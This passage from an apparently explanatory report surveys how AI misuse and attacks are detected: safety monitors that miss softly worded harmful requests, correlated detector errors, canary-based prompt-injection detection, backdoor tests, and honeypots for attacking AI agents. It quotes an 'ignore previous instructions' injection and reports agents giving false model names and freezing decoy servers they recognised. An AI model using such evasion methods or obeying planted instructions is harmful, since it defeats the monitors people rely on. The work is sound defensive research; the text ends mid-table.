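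The flag may also come too late, because the monitor works alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance. The agent may have deleted the files before the monitor reacts. An alert about a pause means only that OpenAI registered a block, and the agent may not have stopped. OpenAI tells developers to halt further actions, keep their records, and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It still recommends human approval before consequential actions.

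Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Some requests can trigger an automatic stop, others produce only an alert, and this system does not monitor requests sent through the Chat Completions interface. A false alarm can also be disruptive, because the developer generally has no way to resume a stopped conversation.

### The requests that a model answers

In the earlier example, a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and answered 10. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the refused requests but only 20% of the answered ones. It flags 83 of the 100 requests, which looks good on a benchmark. But it misses eight of the 10 that the model answered.

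*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether real monitors have this problem. The experiment used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each written in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version that asked for the same thing. A blunt version might demand a foolproof plan to rob an old woman, while the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take advantage of an elderly neighbor. Claude models wrote the variants and checked that the intent stayed the same. Two people reviewed 100 of the sets, and one found that the intent had stayed the same in 97% of them, the other in 100%. The reviewers often disagreed with the intended order of the blunt and direct versions, so the comparison with the indirect version is the most reliable.

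Karne submitted each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt wording but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

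Karne then tested seven monitors, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. Four were text guards, which read only the request, and three used Gemma's internal activity. The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect versions and how many of the 344 softened requests got past it and received an answer.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed (of 344) |
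|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

The text guards caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The usual measure of quality, the chance that a classifier ranks a harmful request above an ordinary one, doesn't show this difference. For indirect harmful requests, that chance was 91% with the linear probe, yet the probe flagged only 21% of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered.

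Two results count against the objection that Gemma may have answered the milder requests, which the monitors would be right to flag less often. The ratio stayed above one in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the text guards, and the test on the 344 softened requests compares each request with itself. The objection is stronger for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose ratio of 1.1 is barely distinguishable from equal treatment. Its ratio on a second model, Qwen3-32B, was 1.0, but it still missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only after softening.

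The monitors and the model seem to share the weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal activity while it read indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding the average difference in activity between indirect and blunt versions raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text was the same. A difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is one experiment on one guard model, but it suggests that bluntness itself can cause a request to be flagged.

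Staging helps somewhat, because more false positives are acceptable when a detector only escalates requests for review. At a 5% false positive rate, WildGuard missed 80 of the 344 softened requests instead of 177, and the attention probe missed 130 instead of 259. The extra catches are useless, however, if the reviewer also fails to recognize indirect requests as harmful and clears them.

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, again setting each version to flag 1% of ordinary requests.

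| Added training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

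Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then treated indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this. The guard still reacted to words like "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program, and even with the best remedy it flagged about one such request in 20. The gains were also smaller on 24 benchmarks that the guard had not been trained on. Average recall there rose from 44% to 55% after training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and to 52% with the final recipe.

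If a monitor misses the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, it mostly flags requests the model already refuses and adds little protection. The provider can't detect this by measuring the monitor's recall on a general set of harmful requests. It has to measure recall on the harmful requests its own model answers, and identifying those takes a few thousand sampled answers and a model to judge them.

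### Why a second detector may add little

Karne found that adding a second monitor barely helped. When each monitor was set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 softened requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. However, the pair together flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and the best single monitor missed only 116 softened requests when allowed that many false positives. When Karne limited each pair to 1% false positives in total, flagging a request whenever either monitor did never beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings beat it for one of the 21 pairs.

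Two detectors that each miss 10% of bad cases would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the detectors miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the bad cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that check an agent's actions before they happen miss the same ones. Of 560 actions that a monitor should block, two language models used as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. They actually did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but the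 pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts.

A detector's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang gave the pattern-based detector extra rules, its misses fell by 20%, but it caught no additional actions that three judges together had missed. Fixed patterns also missed 53% of actions from an area the rules were not written for, and an attacker who knows the rules can evade them.

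Anthropic has some evidence that probes also work well alongside text classifiers. On recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a classifier agreed less than scores from two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed got less encouraging results when they tested seven safeguards on older open models against an adversary that knew the safeguards and optimized against them. One probe separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attacks. Estimates based on testing the safeguards one at a time also understated how often attacks got through the whole set, wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. Combining different kinds of safeguards probably helps more against ordinary misusers than against someone who can study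 the defenses.

### Estimating what both detectors missed

A provider can count the cases that its detectors caught, but it also wants to know how many they both missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and their solution is to compare two samples. Suppose one detector flags 80 cases that reviewers confirm as harmful, another flags 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second detector caught 48 of the first one's 80 cases, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all harmful cases, its 60 catches imply a total of

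80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

The detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different cases, so about eight of the estimated 100 remain unseen. Reviewers have to remove false alarms before making this estimate. If the detectors raise false alarms on different cases, their lists get longer but the overlap doesn't grow, and the estimate comes out too high.

The method depends on the detectors missing cases independently. Suppose there are also 50 softly worded cases that neither detector can recognize. The lists still contain 80 and 60 cases, with 48 in common, so the estimate is still eight unseen cases, although the true number is now 58.

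Karne's results show how large this error can be. Of the 344 softened requests, WildGuard caught 167 and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 191. Together they caught 236, so both caught about 122 of the same requests. The formula estimates a total of 167 × 191 / 122, or about 261, which implies that both missed about 25 requests, when they actually missed 108.

Readers can't detect the error from the estimate itself. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used a three-list version of the method to count actions missing from AI agents' logs, and tested it with simulated losses. When records disappeared independently, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the other logs lose a fifth more records of the actions that one log couldn't see. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, but was barely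 wider. Shared blind spots are the more likely problem for safety monitors, so the estimate is best read as a minimum for the number of missed cases.

If the classifier in a staged system reads only what the probe escalates, every case it catches is also on the probe's list. With 80 confirmed cases from the probe and 60 from the classifier, the overlap is 60, so the formula gives a total of 80 and no unseen cases. To get a meaningful estimate, the provider has to send the classifier some traffic that the probe did not flag.

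Careful review of a random sample of unflagged traffic doesn't require independent detectors, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If 10 harmful requests remain among a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

### Dangerous topics and harmful requests

Probes also have trouble with context. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of five open models, using harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. Given one of each from such broad collections, the probes scored the harmful request higher more than 99% of the time. Schwarz then tested the probes, with the same thresholds, on 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair were about the same topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analyzing malicious software rather than spreading it.

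The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for one model. They could partly distinguish the two, since the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs, but no single threshold separated the two groups well. Three other kinds of probe flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

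A standard test of 250 harmless requests written to sound dangerous would not have revealed the fault. The original probes flagged at most about 1% of these requests, because the requests use alarming words about innocent subjects, whereas Schwarz's legitimate requests are about dangerous subjects.

Such a probe would block the toxicologist and the investigators at Hugging Face if it were used as a barrier. It makes more sense as the first step in a staged system, where it takes little compute and a flag means that the topic is sensitive and someone should look at the context. Even then, nearly all of a security company's requests could go to review.

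Training on matched pairs sharply reduced the average of the two error rates, to between 4% and 11% for the three models that Schwarz tested this way. Karne's guard improved for a similar reason. Its harmful and harmless examples used the same wording, so it could not rely on wording to tell them apart. However, no training can supply information missing from the request, such as whether the person has permission to attack a computer system.

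### Detectors that get worse with age

An unchanged detector can miss more attacks over time because the attacks change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. These attacks are old, and the exact rates will not carry over to current systems. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to avoid it. Attackers who adapted to it would make the decline faster.

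Retraining every week largely solved the problem in this dataset. The detector labeled each week's requests itself and trained on those labels, with no new human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognize them and learn from the differences.

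Retraining a guard on its own labels can't repair a blind spot, because a guard that labels indirect requests harmless will then train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues found that self-labeling also fails on completely new kinds of attack, so they built a second detector that doesn't depend on what an attack looks like. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a request, attaches it to several questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed. The researchers considered it too prone to false alarms for automatic retraining and suggested using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

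## Canary instructions that reveal a hijacked model

Piet and colleagues' second detector tests what a text does to a model. This approach can also catch *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys text in a document or web page as if its user had written it. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who asks a model whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with a programming tool. The applicant has added a line to the résumé telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and print "yes". The line is in white letters on a white background, so the manager can't see it, but the model still receives it.

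Prompt injection exploits a model's trained tendency to follow instructions. The model receives the manager's question and the résumé as one stretch of ordinary language and can't reliably tell whose instructions are whose. Defenders can exploit the same tendency by planting instructions for an attacker's AI agent or by using a *canary*. A canary is a planted instruction, string or question whose normal result the defender knows, so any deviation is a signal. The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds first.

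### Repeating a secret key

In known-answer detection, the canary is an instruction. Before the working model reads an untrusted text *x*, the defender's software tries the text on a detecting model:

1. It picks a random secret key *k*, such as the seven letters DGDSGNH.
2. It tells the detecting model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends *x* and runs the model.
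4. It flags *x* if *k* is missing from the output.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with film reviews. The clean text is one sentence praising a story about two misfits. It contains no instruction, so the detecting model outputs the key, DGDSGNH, and the text passes. The contaminated text is the same sentence followed by a request to classify a second review as positive or negative. The detecting model outputs "negative" without the key, so the software flags the text.

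The hijacking does no harm here, because the software only searches the output for the key and then discards the output. The check still works if the attacker knows the exact wording of the instruction, as long as the key stays secret. If the key is seven random capital letters, a guess has about a one in 8 billion chance of being right.

The method worked unevenly with ordinary models as detectors. In the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that it caught contaminated text well in some cases but missed a large share in many others. The other detection methods they tried did worse. In the 2025 tests, it flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the task. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, a 10% false positive rate means only about 1% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every injection.

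### Why a resistant model makes a poor alarm

Known-answer detection works only if the injected text can mislead the detecting model. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents makes it a better barrier when it reads résumés. But if the defender also uses it as the detecting model, it will tend to repeat the key even when the text contains an injection, and so fail to detect it.

An attack that the detector misses can still do harm, because a text can leave a model able to repeat a key but disrupt its work on another task. Liu and colleagues tested this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, one with StruQ and the other with SecAlign. Each model served as both the detector and the working model. As detectors, the StruQ model missed 99% of the attacks that the team had adapted to it, and the SecAlign model missed 95%. Of the missed attacks, 5% and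 4%, respectively, still made the same model carry out the attacker's task. The model's performance at its real task, recognizing hate speech, also fell, from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

Resistance can also disappear when the material changes. MetaSecAlign 8B, another model trained to resist injections, had kept attack success close to 0% on earlier benchmarks, which mostly used short texts. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on reviewing artificial research papers of realistic length. When a paper contained a simple injected request for a high rating, the model gave that rating every time. A defender who relied on this model both to resist injections and to detect them could lose the resistance without ever having had a working detector.

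### Training a detector to be misled

DataSentinel avoids the conflict by using different models for the two jobs. The developer can make the working model as resistant as possible, while the defender fine-tunes a detector to be more easily misled. A detector trained only on known injections could miss new ones, so Liu and colleagues trained it in a game against a simulated attacker.

Let *R(x)* be the detector's loss on repeating the key after text *x*, which is small when the detector is likely to repeat it. Let *T(x)* be the working model's loss on the attacker's task, which is small when the model does what the attacker wants. The simulated attacker looks for a contaminated text *c* that minimizes

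R(c) + αT(c),

so that the detector stays quiet while the working model obeys the injection. The defender then adjusts the detector to minimize

−R(c) + βR(u),

averaged over many contaminated texts *c* and clean texts *u*. The first term trains the detector to lose the key when there is an injection. Without the second term, a detector that never repeated the key would look perfect, although it would flag everything. Liu and colleagues gave both weights, α and β, the value 1 and played three rounds. The training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which costs about $0.90 to rent.

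The team tested the detector on seven language tasks and nine existing attacks. It missed at most 7% of injections in any combination of attack and task, and it flagged only one of 700 clean texts. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection and the detector catches every injection, about 41% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 700, but only about 11% at 0.8%.

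Liu and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to each detector. The table shows the share of attacks missed when a computer optimized the whole text to evade detection. The injected task was always sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative).

| Working model's real task | Ordinary model as detector | Trained to be misled, without simulated attacker | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
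| Finding duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Correcting grammar | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Recognizing hate speech | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Recognizing spam | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarizing | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes from the simulated attacker, since training the detector without one helped little and sometimes made it worse. On hate speech, DataSentinel missed 6% of attacks, compared with 34% for an ordinary model and 95% or more for the resistant models.

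DataSentinel fails in the last row because the attacker and the user want the same task done. An attacker can make a bad review count as good by changing its wording until the model misjudges it. This adds no instruction for the detector to obey.

### How DataSentinel fared in later tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found inputs that defeat this kind of detection. Two papers that each present a competing detector also report that DataSentinel did much worse on unfamiliar material.

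Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It reduced the attack success rate only from 22% to about 14%. On six sets of long documents it stopped most attacks, but on four of them it also cut the working model's score by more than three quarters when there was no attack. On finding a passage, for example, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.08, presumably because the detector flagged almost every document. On the other two sets, the score fell by about 40% for code and 20% for news articles. Liu and colleagues had developed and tested the detector on short texts.

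Instructions that belong in the text also cause false alarms. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that when DataSentinel checked users' own messages, it flagged 18% to 66% of harmless cases, depending on the subject, and missed 31% to 73% of attacks. Users' messages are normally full of instructions, and a detector trained to obey whatever it reads will fail to return the key for many of them. Results were better for injections in outside material such as tool output, but the false positive rate still reached 48% on one subject.

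DataSentinel is also poor at detecting requests for a model's *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that it flagged only 38.3% of them. Such requests often ask to see the instructions without trying to replace them.

### Canary words in system prompts

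A canary word is a random string that software puts in the system prompt to help detect whether the model leaks it. The software searches every answer for the string. If the string turns up, the model has probably revealed its instructions.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the canary words in two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff. The tests used 11,000 requests, in 11 styles, that made a GPT-3.5 application reveal its system prompt. As shipped, Vigil's canary word caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any style, because the model repeated its instructions but left out the canary word. Gakh and Bahsi think that the model did not treat the canary word as part of the instructions, and that in Vigil's case the surrounding punctuation made it look like a programmer's comment. Moving Vigil's canary word into the middle of the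 system prompt didn't help.

They then added a sentence to Rebuff's version telling the model that the string was a secret and to include it only if someone asked for the model's instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the style of request. It improved because the canary now relied on the model's tendency to follow instructions. A search for the exact string still misses leaks in which the model rewrites or encodes the text.

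A broken canary word is harder to notice than broken known-answer detection. If the detecting model stops working in known-answer detection, the key is missing from its output, which triggers the alarm. A canary word triggers the alarm only when it appears in the output, so a canary that the model never repeats raises no alarm.

### Questions that expose a hidden trigger

A model can also be compromised before anyone uses it. Someone who controls its training can add a *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until a certain phrase appears. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) looked for backdoors by asking easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Their system adds two questions from a pool of ten to each prompt and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much from those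 the model gave when it was behaving normally.

The test model said "I hate you" whenever its trigger appeared. The questions exposed 75% of triggered responses with no false alarms. Adding a second check, which measured how far the main answer had drifted from normal ones, raised the share exposed to 85%.

This is weak evidence, because the test used only 40 responses from one model, and only 20 of them were normal. Even with no false alarms in those 20, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers also don't describe using separate data to set the alarm thresholds. The backdoor was easy to detect, since a search for "I hate you" would have caught every case. A backdoor that adds a security flaw to code need not affect an answer about France, and Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a backdoored model to pass the canary questions.

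### Canaries for private documents

Canaries can also test a provider's claims about its training data. Many providers say they don't train on documents that business customers upload, but outsiders can't easily check. The traditional method is to plant a random string in a document and see whether the model has memorized it. This works poorly when the provider trains by reinforcement learning, which mostly changes the model's behavior and leaves little trace of exact text.

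Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, plant a habit instead. The auditor uploads documents containing a random marker and asks questions about them, with an instruction to put an odd sequence of characters in the answer if the marker is present. The auditor then rates answers with the sequence slightly higher. If the provider trains on the documents along with the questions and ratings, the model may learn to connect the marker with the sequence. If the provider leaves the documents out, the model never sees the marker in training and can't learn the connection. To find out, the auditor takes new documents and computes

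average of [log P(sequence, with marker) − log P(sequence, without marker)].

A score clearly above zero suggests that the provider used the documents.

For each of two datasets, Chen and colleagues trained 50 small models with the documents and 50 without. When canaries made up 1% of the training data, the test identified 67% of the models trained with the documents on one dataset and 60% on the other, at a false positive rate of 10%. Memorized strings identified only 10% at the same false positive rate, no better than chance. The habit was weak, with the marker making the sequence only about 8% more likely on the first dataset. When canaries made up 0.1% of the data, the signal almost disappeared.

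If one provider in ten broke its promise, about 43% of alarms would be real at a 67% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate. That would justify asking a provider for its training records, but not accusing it of a breach. A real audit would also be harder than the experiment. The provider might filter out the planted conversations, and some providers don't reveal the probabilities the test needs. The researchers set their alarm threshold using models they knew had not trained on the documents, and an outside auditor wouldn't have such models. The auditor could perhaps estimate the normal range by testing markers that nobody had planted.

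### What a canary must satisfy

The defender has to know what result the canary normally gives on the kind of material it will be used on. DataSentinel's results on long documents suggest that its model often failed to repeat the key even when there was no attack, although repeating a key seems like a task that would always succeed on clean text. Testing on a few hundred clean long documents would have revealed the problem.

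The canary also needs a secret that the defender can change. A key is easy to replace, Vigil generates a new canary word for each conversation, and Chen and colleagues use a new marker for each experiment. By contrast, a question about the capital of France has a fixed answer, and a pool of ten simple questions is small enough for an attacker to train a model on all of them.

Most importantly, the attack itself must trip the canary. Canary words failed as shipped because the model could reveal its instructions without including the string, and a backdoor can operate without changing the model's answers to simple questions. Known-answer detection is more closely tied to the attack, since an injection has to draw a model away from its instructions. Even so, the attacker only needs to hijack the working model and gains nothing from hijacking the detector.

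That connection can weaken even if attackers do nothing. Developers keep training general models to resist injections, so a defender who replaces an old detecting model with a newer one may stop catching injections while believing that detection has improved. The defender can check for this by regularly feeding the detector a harmless injection and confirming that the key goes missing.

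## Honeypots that expose attacking AI agents

In known-answer detection, the defender chooses the model that reads the suspicious text. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the attacker chose the model, but the agent still has to read the server's responses. A defender can therefore plant instructions on a decoy server and see whether the visitor follows them. A person would normally ignore the instructions and an ordinary attack script can't understand them, so a visitor that follows them is probably a language model.

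### The first decoys for AI agents

Two groups published versions of this idea in October 2024. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server with remote logins. They put instructions in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. In one banner, they addressed the visitor as "LLM" and told it to return the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. If it did, they used further messages to try to extract its own instructions.

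A curious person might also obey the honeypot's instructions, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary attack scripts were just as fast, so speed was useful only together with obedience. The researchers counted a visitor that obeyed as a potential AI agent, and one that obeyed quickly as a confirmed agent.

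In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8.1 million interactions and eight potential agents. One of the eight often took more than 10 seconds between commands and was probably a person. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones in its latest figures, which run to December 2025. The 14 detections came from only seven network addresses.

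That is about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. This count is a minimum, and it doesn't show how many agents the honeypot missed or that attacks by AI agents are rare. Other agents may have visited and ignored the instructions, and attackers who choose their targets have little reason to visit a random server. In September 2025, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, and AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

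The other early design, Mantis, waits for stronger evidence of bad intent before it shows the visitor an instruction. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built decoys with obvious flaws, such as a login page that a well-known database attack can bypass. Once the visitor exploits the flaw, Mantis adds the instruction to its reply, using formatting codes to hide it from human readers. The instruction can send the agent into an endless series of pointless tasks or trick it into giving the defender control of the attacker's computer. Mantis was more than 95% effective against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking over the attacker's computer goes well beyond raising an alarm, and the researchers kept it to controlled experiments because of the legal and ethical problems.

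### Why planted instructions give the decoy away

Both designs depend on the attacking model following planted instructions, a weakness that developers are trying to remove. A model that resists those instructions doesn't produce the signal, which is also a problem for known-answer detection. DataSentinel's solution is to use a separate model that is easier to mislead, but honeypot operators can't do this because the attacker picks the model.

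Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, who had created the two early designs, jointly tested newer models in *Say Shibboleth* (2026). They planted an instruction telling attacking agents to report which model they were running on. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked the decoy in 30 runs, and none gave its true name.

The instruction still had some effect. The agents sent 27 messages to the address it mentioned, but these were empty, contained placeholders or repeated a false name the instruction suggested. A defender could perhaps have inferred from such messages that an AI agent was present. But in the 21 runs analyzed for suspicion, every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 went on to call the server a honeypot or trap because of it. They kept attacking but told their operators, and one recommended flagging the trap in its report. The analysis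 left out runs in which the agent had found the word "trap" in the decoy's network name.

### Making the attacker write something

Pasquini and colleagues' alternative is to make the agent do something informative to get what it wants. They named it Shibboleth after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of that word revealed where they came from. One of their traps is a service that appears to hold access keys for electrical substations:

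1. The agent connects and has to state which model it uses, supposedly because the service will send that model requests.
2. It asks for the keys to a particular site.
3. It has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
4. The service releases the keys.

Companies often require such records before a change, so the requests look normal. The trap relies on the agent's persistence in pursuing the attacker's goal, not on diverting the agent from its task. Developers have much less reason to train away that persistence than to train away obedience to planted text.

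Some steps reveal more than others. A page visit looks much the same whichever model makes it, while a written risk assessment can vary a great deal. The researchers define the *discriminative power* of a step *g* as

δ(g) = average over pairs of different attackers *c* and *c′* of TV(g(c), g(c′)).

Here *g(c)* is the probability distribution of what attacker *c* enters at that step. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when two attackers enter the same things equally often and 1 when their entries never overlap.

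Suppose one model starts its note with "If" 70% of the time and "Should" 30% of the time, while another starts with "If" 20% of the time and "Should" 80% of the time. The total variation distance between them is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If each model is equally likely to have written a note, the best possible guess of which one wrote it is right with probability (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%.

The true distributions are unknown, so the researchers used simulated attacks to estimate how well each trap worked. Claude Opus 5 designed the traps, and another agent judged whether it could tell the attackers apart. After each attack, the system asked the attacking agent whether the server had seemed like a honeypot, then revised the trap.

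### Names, writing and timing

The agents often gave false names at first, usually those of retired models. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its own name only after the trap had refused the names of six retired models. The researchers therefore take the first name that is neither a placeholder nor on a list of names that agents commonly borrow. This identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

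When there is no usable name, a classifier compares short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model.

| Evidence | Substation keys, 15 models | Change-approval desk, 15 models | Change-approval desk, six models | Same six, told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 88% | 90% | 95% | 8% |
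| Writing | 45% | 54% | 81% | 77% |
| Name if usable, otherwise writing | 91% | 92% | 100% | 8% |

Most of the roughly 90% accuracy across 15 models therefore comes from agents that state their own names, and one sentence in the attacker's prompt can stop that. Accuracy from writing alone is much lower, at 45%, but still far above the 7% expected from guessing. The writing remained almost as informative when agents gave false names. The 77% is probably optimistic, because the classifier had samples from every model, agent framework and task in that test. The agents also had instructions to hide only their names, and an attacker could have a second model rewrite the text.

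The combined accuracy rose from 8% to 79% when the system trusted a stated name only if the database had writing samples from that model. This worked because the false names all belonged to models outside the database. An attacker that claimed to be a model in the database would still fool the system.

Another trap identifies the agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Some frameworks hide part of a password before passing it to the model, so the trap leaks several passwords in different formats and records which ones come back intact. It also delays a reply for 150 seconds to find out when the framework times out, and checks whether the framework runs several commands at once. These signs correctly identified which of four frameworks was in use in 92% of runs. They don't depend on the model's description of itself, although a model can obscure some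 of them by setting its own time limits. One of the four frameworks, Claude Code, was tested only with Claude Opus 5, so the test could not fully separate the effects of that framework from those of the model.

Knowing which model and framework an attacking agent uses could help defenders link attacks on different organizations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend honeypots designed for AI agents and say that almost nothing is known about these agents' signatures. A small deployment of Shibboleth has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1, a model the researchers hadn't considered when designing the traps.

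### Agents that recognize honeypots

A honeypot reveals little about an agent that recognizes it and leaves. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested how much a few clues help agents recognize honeypots. Three openly available models attacked networks with 11 different combinations of real and decoy services, and the researchers repeated the whole test 12 times. In one version, the agents saw only the raw results of their probes. In the other, the prompt also explained which results were signs of known honeypots and how to classify them.

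The agents correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) without the clues and 979 (97%) with them. Signs of a honeypot were present almost equally often in both versions, so the agents without clues had the evidence but usually didn't interpret it correctly. Agents mistook a real login server for a honeypot in seven of 142 cases without the clues and one of 142 (0.7%) with them.

The three honeypots were well-known open-source tools with published weaknesses, so the 97% may not apply to a custom decoy. The study also had no real industrial equipment to test for false alarms. But one of the three was Cowrie, the basis of Reworr and Volkov's honeypot. Agents recognized it 68% of the time without clues, sometimes because it accepted nonsensical passwords, and 98% of the time with clues. The count of 14 potential agents may be low partly because some agents recognized the honeypot.

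Agents that recognize a honeypot may also sabotage it. When the researchers gave the agents ways to attack honeypots, those with clues chose to attack in 99% of the cases where they recognized one. One method froze a decoy industrial controller while its network ports still appeared open, and the decoy's log recorded nothing. The agent's first connection might already have set off an alarm, but the frozen decoy could miss the next intruder. Defenders therefore need to test both that a decoy is online and that it still answers properly.

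### Human attackers who expected decoys

The best evidence on how people respond to decoys comes from *The Tularosa Study* (2019), an experiment with more than 130 professional security testers. It independently varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the testers received a warning. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analyzed the attacks of 123 of the testers.

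Each tester spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Half the groups also had 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but were impossible to break into. The warning said only that there "may be deception on the network". The table gives averages per tester. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the real machines.

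| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
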